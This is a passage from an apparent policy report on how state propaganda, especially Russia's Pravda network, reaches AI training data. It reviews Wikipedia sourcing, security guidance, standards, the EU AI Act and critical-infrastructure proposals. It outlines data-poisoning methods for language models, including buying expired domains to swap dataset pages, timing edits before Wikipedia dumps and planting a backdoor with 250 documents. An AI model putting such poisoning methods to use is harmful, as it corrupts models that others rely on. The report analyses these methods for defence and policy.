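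The ratings depend on how an outlet behaves as well as which government funds it. A June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's perennial sources list shows that editors deprecated Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, for publishing disinformation. In 2024 they also deprecated Radio y Televisión Martí, which the US government funds to reach Cubans, partly because it promoted propaganda. Yet they rate Radio Free Asia, also funded by the US government, as generally reliable. They couldn't agree on whether RIA Novosti, one of the Pravda network's main sources, is reliable, but they generally accept it as a source for the Russian government's official positions.

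These ratings distinguish between sources more finely than a list of hostile states could, and the editors publish their reasons. The ratings also affect how long citations stay in articles. In 2023 Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after English Wikipedia deprecated or blacklisted its source.

Editors wrote the list to decide what an encyclopedia should cite, not to filter training data. They rate Reddit and most preprints (scientific papers that haven't been through peer review) as generally unreliable. That makes sense for footnotes, but a model trained without either would miss a lot of ordinary conversation and recent science. Editors also warn that the list doesn't ban sources. Some ratings are contested, and a company that adopted the whole list would take on those disputes. When editors downgraded the Anti-Defamation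 League on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in 2024, more than 40 Jewish organisations objected.

### Pravda links on Wikipedia

In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. DFRLab worries that the links launder material from sanctioned Russian outlets and carry it into AI models.

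The link count doesn't establish that this is happening, though it may be. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, which DFRLab regards as the first version of the network, and VIGINUM found that the network's oldest sites mostly carry harmless local news. Many of the Russian pages were biographies or accounts of regional politics. Ukrainian editors used some of the links to document Russian military losses, a use the operators are very unlikely to have intended.

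A model trained on a Wikipedia page that links to a Pravda article could learn the sentence that the link supports, but the page doesn't contain the article itself. DFRLab sorted the pages by subject and didn't check whether those sentences were true.

DFRLab didn't track what editors later did with the links. In June 2025, English Wikipedia's list of sources had no entry for the network under "Pravda", though editors can remove a link without one. Their treatment of two similar pro-Russian sites, SouthFront and NewsFront, better shows what they can do. By April 2022, English editors had removed most references to such sites and blacklisted these two. Other editions had done less. EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project on Russian disinformation, found four pro-Russian outlets cited in at least 625 articles, including 136 in Russian, 70 in Arabic and 52 in Spanish.

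The difference arises because each language edition sets its own rules. A dispute over archive.today, a service that saves copies of web pages, shows how hard it is to act across all editions. English Wikipedia editors blacklisted it in February 2026 because it had altered some saved pages and taken part in a cyberattack. The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reports that more than 200 editors joined the discussion. The French edition also blacklisted the service, but an administrator refused to block it on every Wikimedia site because there were "too many usages on too many wikis" and English editors couldn't decide for everyone.

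Letting each language edition of Wikipedia set its own rules is a decent way to run an encyclopedia, since few Arabic-speaking editors would want to take orders from English-speaking ones. But protection is likely to be weakest in small languages, where there are fewer editors to notice a bad source and a few pages can make up a sizeable share of a corpus.

Wikipedia editors can fix an article within minutes, but they can't fix a copy that a developer has already downloaded. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text in a training corpus. Developers could reduce that risk without the editors' help by comparing several copies of a page made at different times.

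Wikipedia's volunteer editors already take risks that AI companies' staff would not expect to face. In 2022, Belarusian authorities arrested Mark Bernstein, an editor of Russian Wikipedia, over his work on articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a court sentenced him to three years of restricted freedom. It would be unreasonable to expect people in his position to protect commercial chatbots as well.

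### What to expect of site owners

Newspapers and blogs have also helped the Pravda network without meaning to. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 sites that had linked to the network's articles in the year to July 2025. ISD examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and found that 81 percent of the pages treated the Pravda article as credible, while 3 percent explained that it belonged to a Russian-aligned operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the sites that treated the network as an ordinary source.

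These links can do harm even when the writer is debunking the story, because search engines treat a link as a sign that a page is worth finding. They may also be one reason Common Crawl began archiving more of the English Pravda site in late 2024, although nobody has shown this.

Site owners have a fairly clear duty here, and it has little to do with AI. Journalists should find out who runs a website before citing it. ISD has made this easier with a free browser extension that marks the network's pages. An editor who enforces this rule mainly protects readers, and any benefit to language models is a side effect.

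Comment sections are a harder case. Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require people to log in, limit how often they can post and watch for repetitive comments. Busy sites often already do this because spam drives readers away. The owner of a cycling blog that has been inactive since 2019 probably won't. That person's ignorance is a fair excuse by Thompson's test, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for a model's output about Ukraine.

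Approaching the companies and volunteers who make the software might be more productive. WordPress, the most common tool for building websites, runs 85.2 percent of the pages on which the researchers found comments. A safer default setting in WordPress would reach many neglected blogs, at least those that still install updates. But every extra step puts off some honest commenters.

Platforms have information that developers lack. A site's owner can see that forty comments came from one account in ten minutes, while a developer later sees forty separate pages with a paragraph of opinion at the bottom. But an owner who spots this will normally just delete the comments. No law requires owners to report them to AI companies, and they would gain nothing by doing so. Many publishers believe these companies took their work without paying for it, so they seem unlikely to report out of goodwill.

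Developers have a reason to act and a simpler way to do it. Graf and colleagues propose that text-extraction software should recognise comments and either remove them or filter them separately from the article. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Removing all comments would lose some useful training material, since people explain things well when they argue with each other, but one team could make the change for its whole corpus without persuading bloggers to act.

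## Security guidance, technical standards and the EU AI Act

Security agencies, standards bodies and EU lawmakers have all addressed poisoned training data, and they leave most of the work to developers. They mainly ask developers to protect files from tampering and to record where the files came from. Good records make it much easier to act on a warning about a propaganda site, but none of these rules makes anyone responsible for giving that warning.

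### What the security agencies advise

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary.

The agencies wrote the guide mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* names the defence industry, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They are a slightly odd audience for advice on training data, since an electricity company that buys a chatbot can question the supplier but can't filter the data used to train it. The passages most relevant to this report are those addressed to companies that build large models.

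The guidance covers three risks. The first is the data supply chain, because data that someone else collected may contain bad material. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning. The third is data drift, where the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for instance because a supplier switches from miles to kilometres.

The agencies suggest using the speed of a change to tell drift from an attack, since slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be hostile. That works for a hacker who alters a database overnight, but the changes caused by a government publishing the same message for ten years would look like drift.

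The agencies recommend ten practices, many of them ordinary data security measures such as encryption, access controls and safe deletion. The most relevant ones concern digital signatures, provenance and trusted infrastructure.

Signatures depend on a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file changes the code. To sign a file, its owner uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed exactly this version. The agencies want owners to sign the original data and anyone who later changes it to sign the new version.

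A provenance database records where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. People can add entries but can't alter old ones. Trusted infrastructure means computers that check every access request and keep sensitive work separate, so that an intruder in one part of a network can't quietly change data in another.

### What a signature can prove

Suppose a developer's crawler copies one of the twenty Pravda pages about Zelenskyy's supposed phone call to the Belgian prime minister, and the developer's software signs the page and logs its address and the time. If an intruder later edits the stored copy, the hash no longer matches and the developer can discard the file. An unedited copy passes every check even though the call probably never happened, because the signature and log confirm only that the file is the one the crawler collected and which site it came from.

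The same is true of the machinery manufacturer whose website repeats a Chinese government script. A perfect provenance record would list the manufacturer as the source of the text.

The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed labels in which a publisher can state who made a picture or article and who edited it. They acknowledge that a label can't show whether the content is true. The labels also depend on the publisher's cooperation, and a network that exists partly to hide the origin of Russian state media has no reason to cooperate.

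Hashes work well against an attack called split-view poisoning. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the page, so later developers get something the dataset's curators never saw. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the curators publish a hash of each original page, a developer can spot the replacement and discard it.

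Hashes don't help against frontrunning, where someone edits a page just before a scheduled copy. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so a vandal can make a change too late for editors to catch it before the copy is made. A hash of that copy would only show that the vandalized text hasn't changed since. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until editors have reviewed them.

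Ordinary web crawls are even harder to secure. The agencies acknowledge that nobody has vetted the pages and there is no approved original to compare them with. They call choosing which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and instead recommend consensus, which means accepting something, such as an image caption, only if it appears on many different websites.

This advice could backfire against the Pravda network. The test would stop an attacker who had hijacked one site, but a network of more than 150 sites can create a consensus by itself. The test would also reject a true story that only one local newspaper reported. It might work if developers counted independent owners instead of sites, but they would then need to know who owns each site, and so would have to make the judgement about domains that the agencies wanted to avoid.

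### Who has to filter, according to the agencies

The agencies recognise disinformation as a form of data poisoning. They recommend removing misleading material where feasible, checking facts and sources, and adding enough good data to outnumber the bad. They note that adding good data works only if the poisoned examples are few. Even then it can fail, as it did against the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Propaganda may be easier to dilute.

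The guidance makes organisations responsible for ensuring that the data they use contains no malicious or inaccurate material, and those who build large models must make every effort to filter it out. The agencies concede that they can't prescribe precise methods and call filtering a "best-effort endeavor". They say an organisation that can't afford the necessary checks should avoid web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

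Taken literally, that advice would have stopped Tilde from training its model, because it could not have checked its web collections properly. Only rich companies could then train large models, and they have less reason to care about Latvian.

Buyers should also consider asking for a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no "known compromised data". The word "known" weakens this a lot, because a developer that had never looked at VIGINUM's list of Pravda sites could sign it honestly.

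The ten practices describe developers' responsibilities in detail but not the agencies' own. None involves the agencies telling developers which sites a foreign government runs, although the NSA and the FBI are better placed to find out than almost any company.

### NIST, ETSI and ISO

Three standards bodies have published relevant work, ranging from definitions to fairly specific requirements. NIST's current contribution, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), catalogues attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. The team came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security.

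The NIST (2025) catalogue, published in March of that year, recommends hash checks to guard against hijacked domains. It says developers can also try to filter out poisoned text, but that finding it in a large corpus "may be very difficult". Its examples of real poisoning attacks are not much like propaganda. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day, spammers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's filter, and someone submitted misleading samples to a service that identifies malicious software. All three systems kept learning from what people sent them after release, so the attackers did not have to publish material for years or wait for a crawler to collect it.

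Vassilev and colleagues intended the catalogue to give other standards a common vocabulary. It's useful for that, but it only defines terms and doesn't set requirements for developers.

The European standards organisation ETSI has come closer to a usable rule. Its security committee wrote *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. According to Wired-Gov, it derives from a British government code of practice and earlier guidelines from British and American cyber agencies.

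The committee assumes that developers will probably find poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it. It recommends recording at least the address of each page and when they copied it, so that they can check whether a reported attack reached their data. Because these details are only recommended, a developer could probably satisfy the requirement with something much vaguer, such as the name of a Common Crawl archive.

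The detailed record would be far more useful. When VIGINUM published its updated list of Pravda sites in December 2024, a developer with such a record could have searched it for every address on the list. The crawl date matters because domains change hands, and a page copied when the site was a local newspaper shouldn't be treated as suspect because a propagandist later bought the address.

ETSI also requires developers to tell the businesses that run their models about any security threat they can't fix, and those businesses must tell their users. It's unclear whether this covers propaganda, because the standard defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data to compromise a system's performance or behaviour, and a propagandist might want the model to perform well. If it does, a customer might receive a notice that a model's answers about Russian politics could reflect state media.

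No law currently requires AI companies to follow the ETSI standard, as far as its official listings show. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no linked EU directive or regulation. The deadline of 30 September 2026 for adopting the standard and withdrawing anything that conflicted with it applied to national standards bodies, not AI companies. A customer can still write the standard into a contract. This would be sensible for a defence ministry buying a model it intends to run itself, particularly if the contract made the page addresses compulsory.

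The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address the subject through data quality. Their standard ISO/IEC 5259-3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to its summary, does not define detailed methods or metrics (ISO, 2024). A company sets its own quality goals and must show that it manages its data to meet them. A companion standard helps a company's leaders oversee this process (ISO, 2025).

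The introductory ISO (2024) standard covers provenance in less than a page, judging by its table of contents. The part on quality measures refers to a separate technical report for poisoning, according to the AI Standards Hub.

A company could use this framework to limit its reliance on state media. If it decided that no government's outlets should supply more than a fifth of the company's text about that government, the standard would require it to measure and document that share. Another company could follow the same standard without mentioning propaganda, since a Pravda article can meet ordinary measures of quality by being complete, recent and correctly formatted. Like the other standards discussed here, ISO's are voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise.

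### The duty to resist data poisoning

The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions data poisoning by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate training data.

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. The duty would probably cover a program that marks history essays, but it usually would not cover a general chatbot that answers the same pupils' history questions, even though the chatbot seems a likelier route for propaganda.

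It is also unclear whether publishing propaganda counts as an attack under the Act. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. TigerWeb needs no authorisation to publish on its own websites, and the crawler collected the pages from there. A lawyer could reply that the developer never authorised anyone to steer its model, and that training on unchecked web pages is itself a vulnerability. Even then, an attack must be an attempt to manipulate the data. The evidence of intent is suggestive for the Pravda network and almost absent for Chinese newspaper scripts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with the Act's security provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so the uncertainty is not limited to propaganda.

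The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but six days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duty unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. One reason the lawmakers gave for the delay was that standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards, which companies were waiting for to learn what compliance meant.

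### The duty to publish a summary

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new model of this kind on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. The EU's AI Office could begin enforcing this a year later, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

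Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively but had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. OpenAI and others faced little risk at that point because the fines were still more than six months away.

The form could help researchers find propaganda, although it doesn't ask about it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. If a company's crawl resembled Common Crawl's in August 2026, that list would contain about 3.3 million domains. A site with 40,000 pages in that crawl, like the English-language Pravda site in late 2025, would easily make the list, because the crawl's 2.14 billion pages could include at most about 54,000 domains that large. Anyone could then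 compare the company's list with VIGINUM's.

The site could be left off the list. Small companies have to name only the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list covers pages that the developer scraped or had someone scrape for it, so a developer that used Common Crawl's archive would probably have to name only the archive. If the site is listed, that shows only that the developer scraped it and used some of its content, since the form doesn't require the exact mix of sources.

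The summary also leaves out pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The European Commission acknowledges that such pages can significantly affect the answers, but disclosing them is voluntary because the Act refers to "training". Most of the evidence that propaganda reaches users concerns these retrieved pages.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't look for propaganda itself or check whether specific content went into a model. The Commission hopes researchers will use the summaries to study the risks in training data. In practice, then, finding a hostile site is left to academics and journalists who have time to read the list.

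### Models with systemic risk

The Act places further duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing a systemic risk. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have also applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left them in place.

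Whether the cybersecurity duty requires providers to keep propaganda out depends, as under Article 15, on whether a published web page counts as an attack. The duty to assess risks may be more promising. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Act's introductory text lists harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks. A model that repeated a foreign government's false claims to millions of voters would plausibly pose such a risk, whether or not that government meant to influence AI. The provider could then choose its own remedy, such as filtering the corpus, tuning the model or controlling what it retrieves.

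This is probably the EU's best legal basis, but it is weak. Researchers haven't shown that Pravda pages changed any model through training, and in Latvia's election most of the hostile citations were to openly Russian sources. A provider could assess the risk to its training data and plausibly argue that it is small. Smaller developers such as Tilde, which rely most on public archives, are unlikely to have the duty.

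### What standards bodies could decide

Standards bodies are good at the part of this problem that requires no political judgment. If every developer kept the same record of web addresses and dates, an agency or a nonprofit could publish a machine-readable list of suspect pages. Each developer could then report how many of those pages it had used.

A standard could also require the safeguards that Tilde's blocklist lacked, such as a way for excluded publishers to complain. The same rule would apply to a list of Russian sites and a list of sites that Israel pays for, without naming either country. Leaving countries out also makes agreement easier, because ISO's members are national standards bodies, including those of Russia and China. They might agree on how to record the source of a web page, but never on a list of hostile state media.

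Critics can fairly object that good records don't keep propaganda out of training data. A developer could sign every file, log every web address and still train on the entire Pravda network. If the developer then received a certificate, buyers might trust the model more than they should. The committee that wrote the rules would face little accountability, since ETSI accepts no liability for damage resulting from the use of its standards and voters can't remove the committee's members.

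Another objection is that regulation and standards move too slowly. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by more than a year, partly because the standards were late, while a propagandist can register a new domain in minutes. A committee therefore couldn't keep a blocklist up to date. Slowness matters less for a record-keeping rule, which doesn't have to change whenever websites change.

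Tests are more difficult because somebody has to decide which answers are correct. The Institute of the Estonian Language could decide what counted as Russian propaganda for its test, and few people in Estonia would object. An international committee would have to decide contested questions, such as whether a model should call Taiwan a country. Even the NSA's technical guidance includes political material. Its passage on statistical bias cites a US executive order requiring government AI to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which no statistical method can define.

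A standards body could avoid some of this by specifying how to run a test and letting others choose the questions. It could set the languages, the number of repetitions, whether the model may search the web and how to check the grading. It could also adopt Waight and colleagues' comparison, which tests whether a model describes a government more favourably in that country's language than in English. The body could require developers to publish that difference without deciding which answer is right.

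## Proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure

In 2026, two Washington policy groups proposed that the US government treat AI as critical infrastructure, as it already treats power stations, banks and dams. Designation would give AI companies a lead agency and a regular way to hear about threats, and it could help protect data centres and stored files. It would do much less to keep propaganda out of training data, because propagandists can get it there without breaking into any systems.

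### What designation does

Congress defined critical infrastructure in a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the definition covers physical or virtual systems so vital to the United States that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Presidents have since used directives to divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water, financial services and information technology.

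Each sector has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA leads eight sectors and coordinates the rest. Each sector has also had a council of government agencies and a council of companies and trade associations, which meet to discuss threats. Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which firms warn each other about attacks.

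Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designated industries can get security software, help after an attack and tailored threat intelligence from the government, often for free.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure imposes very few requirements. The owners of a power station or a bank remain responsible for protecting it. According to the law firm Freshfields, lead agencies can impose requirements only under their existing powers and have to ask Congress for new ones. They may also leave existing powers unused, as the Transportation Security Administration did for years with pipeline security. It relied on voluntary standards until a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021.

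The main exception is a 2022 law that will require many companies in the 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. CISA proposed the detailed rules in April 2024 but was still arranging public meetings about them for March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule*.

It's also hard to tell how well the voluntary part works. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found fewer than half the sectors had strong, active groups of companies. Ten years later, government auditors found that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had a procedure for checking whether its efforts worked. The food industry's ISAC closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and didn't return under that name until 2023.

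### Is the current framework still in force?

The current list of sectors comes from National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024. It still seems to be in force, but perhaps not for long. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 and gave his national security adviser 180 days to recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. A year later, the Congressional Research Service reported that the resulting policy documents were still not available. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* treated NSM-22 as the governing framework.

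The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* came out that same month. Trump's order had called for such a strategy as the basis for revising the older guidance, so a replacement for NSM-22 could follow. The president may therefore soon rewrite the list of critical infrastructure sectors. That could help those lobbying for a seventeenth, since it's easier to add a sector to a document that officials are already redrafting.

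In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board and the legal framework for the councils where companies and officials had talked in confidence. It replaced the framework with ANCHOR-CI in July 2026. The American Hospital Association (2026) lists four possible types of council under ANCHOR-CI, for sectors, groups of sectors, industries and regions. ANCHOR-CI expires after two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it.

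Sensitive meetings can still be private, but AI companies might dislike two changes reported by HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication. CISA now approves council members, whereas companies used to choose their own representatives. The new framework also lacks the old liability protection, which let executives discuss incidents together without antitrust or regulatory risk.

Losing that protection could matter a lot for training data. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared the lists of websites they exclude from training and agreed on a common list, an outlet on it might accuse them of an illegal boycott. Their lawyers would probably have advised them not to compare lists.

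### A sector for all of AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, makes the broader of the two proposals. The group wants the president to designate a whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, covering organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It divides the sector into four parts: the models and the software for building them, the data centres and hardware that run them, the chip industry, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

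Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue in their report that AI passes four tests that CISA proposed for recognising a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector's parts must have common functions, a disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and companies must stand to gain from coordination.

Supporters of designation point out that a few companies make the models that everyone else builds on, and that these companies train on much of the same data. A fault in one model could therefore spread to hospitals, banks and government offices at once. This is a good argument, and it applies rather well to propaganda. If several developers use the same Common Crawl archive and none of them recognises a state-run site in it, their models could all pick up the same slant, and a user who compared one chatbot with another wouldn't notice it.

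They list threats including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the copying of a model's abilities by questioning it at length, attacks on chip supplies, and spying on data centres through their sounds and power use. They also list the poisoning of training data, which they count among the dangers "without parallels in other sectors". This helps them explain why AI deserves its own sector when the government refused one to biotechnology because officials considered its risks too ordinary.

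The report gives poisoned data as one reason to designate AI as critical infrastructure, but its recommendations do very little about poisoning, and it doesn't explain how designation would keep poisoned data out. Training corpora are not among the four parts of the proposed sector, and the discussion of poisoning focuses on malicious code without mentioning web text or propaganda. The most detailed proposals are for data centre security standards and audits, and for research grants to develop the technology needed to meet those standards.

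Kelly and Maksimov propose a lead agency for AI that would work with other agencies and companies on security standards. The government would identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage and give them priority. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents. Intelligence agencies would assess the risks to the sector and share their findings with industry where the law allows. This sharing is the most useful measure for protecting training data because it could tell companies which websites are hostile, although an assessment of risks to a whole industry might not name any.

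### A sector for data centres

The American Security Project's narrower proposal would make AI data centres the seventeenth sector, with CISA in charge. It focuses mainly on "continuity of compute", which means keeping the machines running despite power cuts, sabotage, hacking and military attack. On 1 March 2026, for example, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

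The paper doesn't discuss training data, which is reasonable given its subject. Protecting data centres from physical attack has little in common with protecting training data from manipulation. Everyone notices when a bombed data centre stops working, but a model trained on propaganda answers questions as fluently as before. Guards and backup generators also do nothing to keep propaganda out of the training data.

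The American Security Project seems too optimistic about what designation would do, even for buildings. It says lead agencies can set minimum security requirements, but Freshfields' account of the memorandum suggests that they can do so only where another law already lets them. For instance, the American Security Project complains that no federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centres, but adding data centres to a presidential list wouldn't create such a rule.

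### Doubts about a new sector

Hayden told CyberScoop that he expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead the AI sector. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already works with every department, but under Trump the Commerce and Treasury departments have played larger parts in AI policy. Hayden said he had seen the same problem with the proposed space sector, whose supporters needed everyone in government to agree on one lead agency, which made it "very difficult to get those documents across the finish line".

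Space is an awkward precedent for another reason. Officials explained in 2024 that a separate space sector made no sense because satellites were already so much a part of other sectors. This seems at least as true of AI, and Kelly and Maksimov show at length how deeply finance, energy and government depend on it. They reply that space already had regulators and AI has no equivalent. That distinction is fair, but it may be a better argument for a regulator than for a council.

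Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he doubts that it can simply tell the AI industry to work like the other sectors, because the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. CISA may also lack the staff to take on another sector. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports from spring 2025 that resignations could affect up to a third of CISA's workforce.

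A new sector may not be necessary. Hayden said that under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors, and frontier models could fall under information technology or telecommunications. AI developers also needn't wait for the president to designate a sector before setting up an AI-ISAC, since space firms founded their own ISAC in 2019 and have run it without a designated sector.

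### The election precedent

The US government has once before designated a target of foreign influence as critical infrastructure. On 6 January 2017, Jeh Johnson, the outgoing secretary of homeland security, added election infrastructure to the existing government facilities sector. Russian hackers had probed state election systems the previous year and broken into Illinois's voter registration database. On the day of Johnson's announcement, US intelligence agencies published their conclusion that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the presidential election.

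Some of the state officials who run American elections had objected since Johnson raised the idea in August 2016. Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, suspected that the federal government was using security as a pretext to take over elections. Other officials complained that nobody had explained what designation would mean in practice. Johnson promised that it would not bring federal regulation or oversight, and that states would get help only if they asked. The National Association of Secretaries of State still passed a resolution opposing the designation the month after he made it.

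The designation didn't lead to the takeover they feared. States kept control of their elections, and participation stayed voluntary. Federal, state and local officials formed a council in 2017, and an information sharing and analysis center for elections opened in 2018. In February 2025 the same association of secretaries of state wrote to the homeland security secretary to praise CISA's security checks on polling places, its classified briefings and its help after cyber incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service.

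A few weeks later, the Trump administration cancelled federal funding for the elections ISAC. State officials, who had worried that the federal government would do too much, had come to depend on a service it could withdraw in a day. Some federal help remains. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced free, voluntary services for election officials, including scans for software weaknesses and warnings about threats, according to Newsroom America.

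For training data, the most useful part of this history is that Johnson didn't designate the news or the internet, although the intelligence agencies had described Russian state broadcasts and paid social media posts in the same report as the hacking. He designated polling places, voting machines, voter databases and the systems that count and report votes, whose security doesn't depend on what voters have read.

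CISA later became involved with speech when it passed election officials' complaints about false posts on voting to social media companies. Republicans attacked this as censorship, and the Trump administration ended CISA's work on disinformation in 2025. This history makes CISA an odd choice to tell AI companies which foreign websites carry propaganda. It might be the right agency to protect data centres and still be unwilling to oversee the training data of the models they house.

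### How well does a corpus fit?

A data centre has an owner, an address and a perimeter, so the owner can recognise and report an attack such as a cut fence or a hacked cooling system. A web corpus is collected from pages published by millions of people in many countries. When a crawler copies an article from one of TigerWeb's own sites, it is hard to see what the developer would report as an incident.

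The legal definition also fits data poisoning poorly. It refers to "incapacity or destruction", but the files in a poisoned corpus still open and training runs normally. CISA's definition of its 55 national critical functions is broader and includes the "corruption" of a function as well as its disruption. That wording fits much better, but CISA uses the list to analyse risks, and the list doesn't change the statute.

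The effect would also have to be debilitating for the United States. Even the slant that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language answers is far less severe than a power grid failure. A hidden fault in a model that writes hospital software would come closer to that standard, and Kelly and Maksimov seem to have this kind of poisoning in mind.

#### Stored datasets

The copy of a corpus on a developer's own servers would be fairly easy to designate. It has an owner and a location, and an intruder who changed it would be committing an ordinary computer crime. Kelly and Maksimov could include stored datasets by adding a few words to their definition.

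Designating AI as critical infrastructure would be worthwhile. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using only 250 documents, which a dishonest employee could slip into a corpus of billions. Under the designation, a developer could get CISA's help in checking who has access to its files, and it would probably have to report a serious break-in. The NSA's advice on signatures and hashes is well suited to this kind of insider tampering. But none of these measures would affect pages that the developer itself had copied from the web.

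#### A major archive

Common Crawl is a harder case. It falls outside the sector Kelly and Maksimov define, because its main purpose is to archive the web for anyone who wants it, and AI training is only one use. It also might not count as vital. If the archive disappeared, developers would still have the copies they had downloaded, and the biggest companies could rely on their own crawlers. Small developers would suffer most, and many of them, like Tilde in Latvia, are not American.

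CISA's director might be able to add Common Crawl to the information technology sector without waiting for the president. Common Crawl would benefit from free security scans and a warning when someone tries to tamper with its files.

The connection might reduce trust in Common Crawl, though. Common Crawl depends on site owners around the world to let its crawler in, and some would be less willing if it appeared on an American national security list. If independent publishers left first, their departure would add to the shift towards state-controlled outlets that Li and colleagues found. Common Crawl would do better to accept help with its servers but keep the government out of its choice of pages.

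#### The open web

The government could not sensibly designate the open web as critical infrastructure on the grounds that it supplies training data. Much of the web belongs to people outside the United States, whom an American lead agency couldn't invite to a council or ask to meet a security standard. The government could try to list the most important sites, but it has struggled to list even physical assets. The Congressional Research Service reports that the national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks.

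Officials would have to judge what websites publish to decide which of the millions of domains in Common Crawl's archive belonged to a protected corpus. They never had to do this when designating dams. Mistakenly listing a minor physical site, such as a petting zoo, wastes some money, but a newspaper excluded from the corpus could reasonably ask whether the government disliked its reporting.

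## Sanctions, domain seizures and account removals

Governments and companies can also act against the people who publish propaganda. The EU has imposed sanctions on TigerWeb, the company that runs the Pravda network. The US has seized domains from another Russian campaign, and OpenAI has banned accounts that promoted a dubious research institute. These measures make propaganda harder to publish, but they don't remove text that a crawler has already copied. It is also unclear whether EU sanctions forbid AI companies from training on such text or quoting it.

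### Freezing TigerWeb's assets

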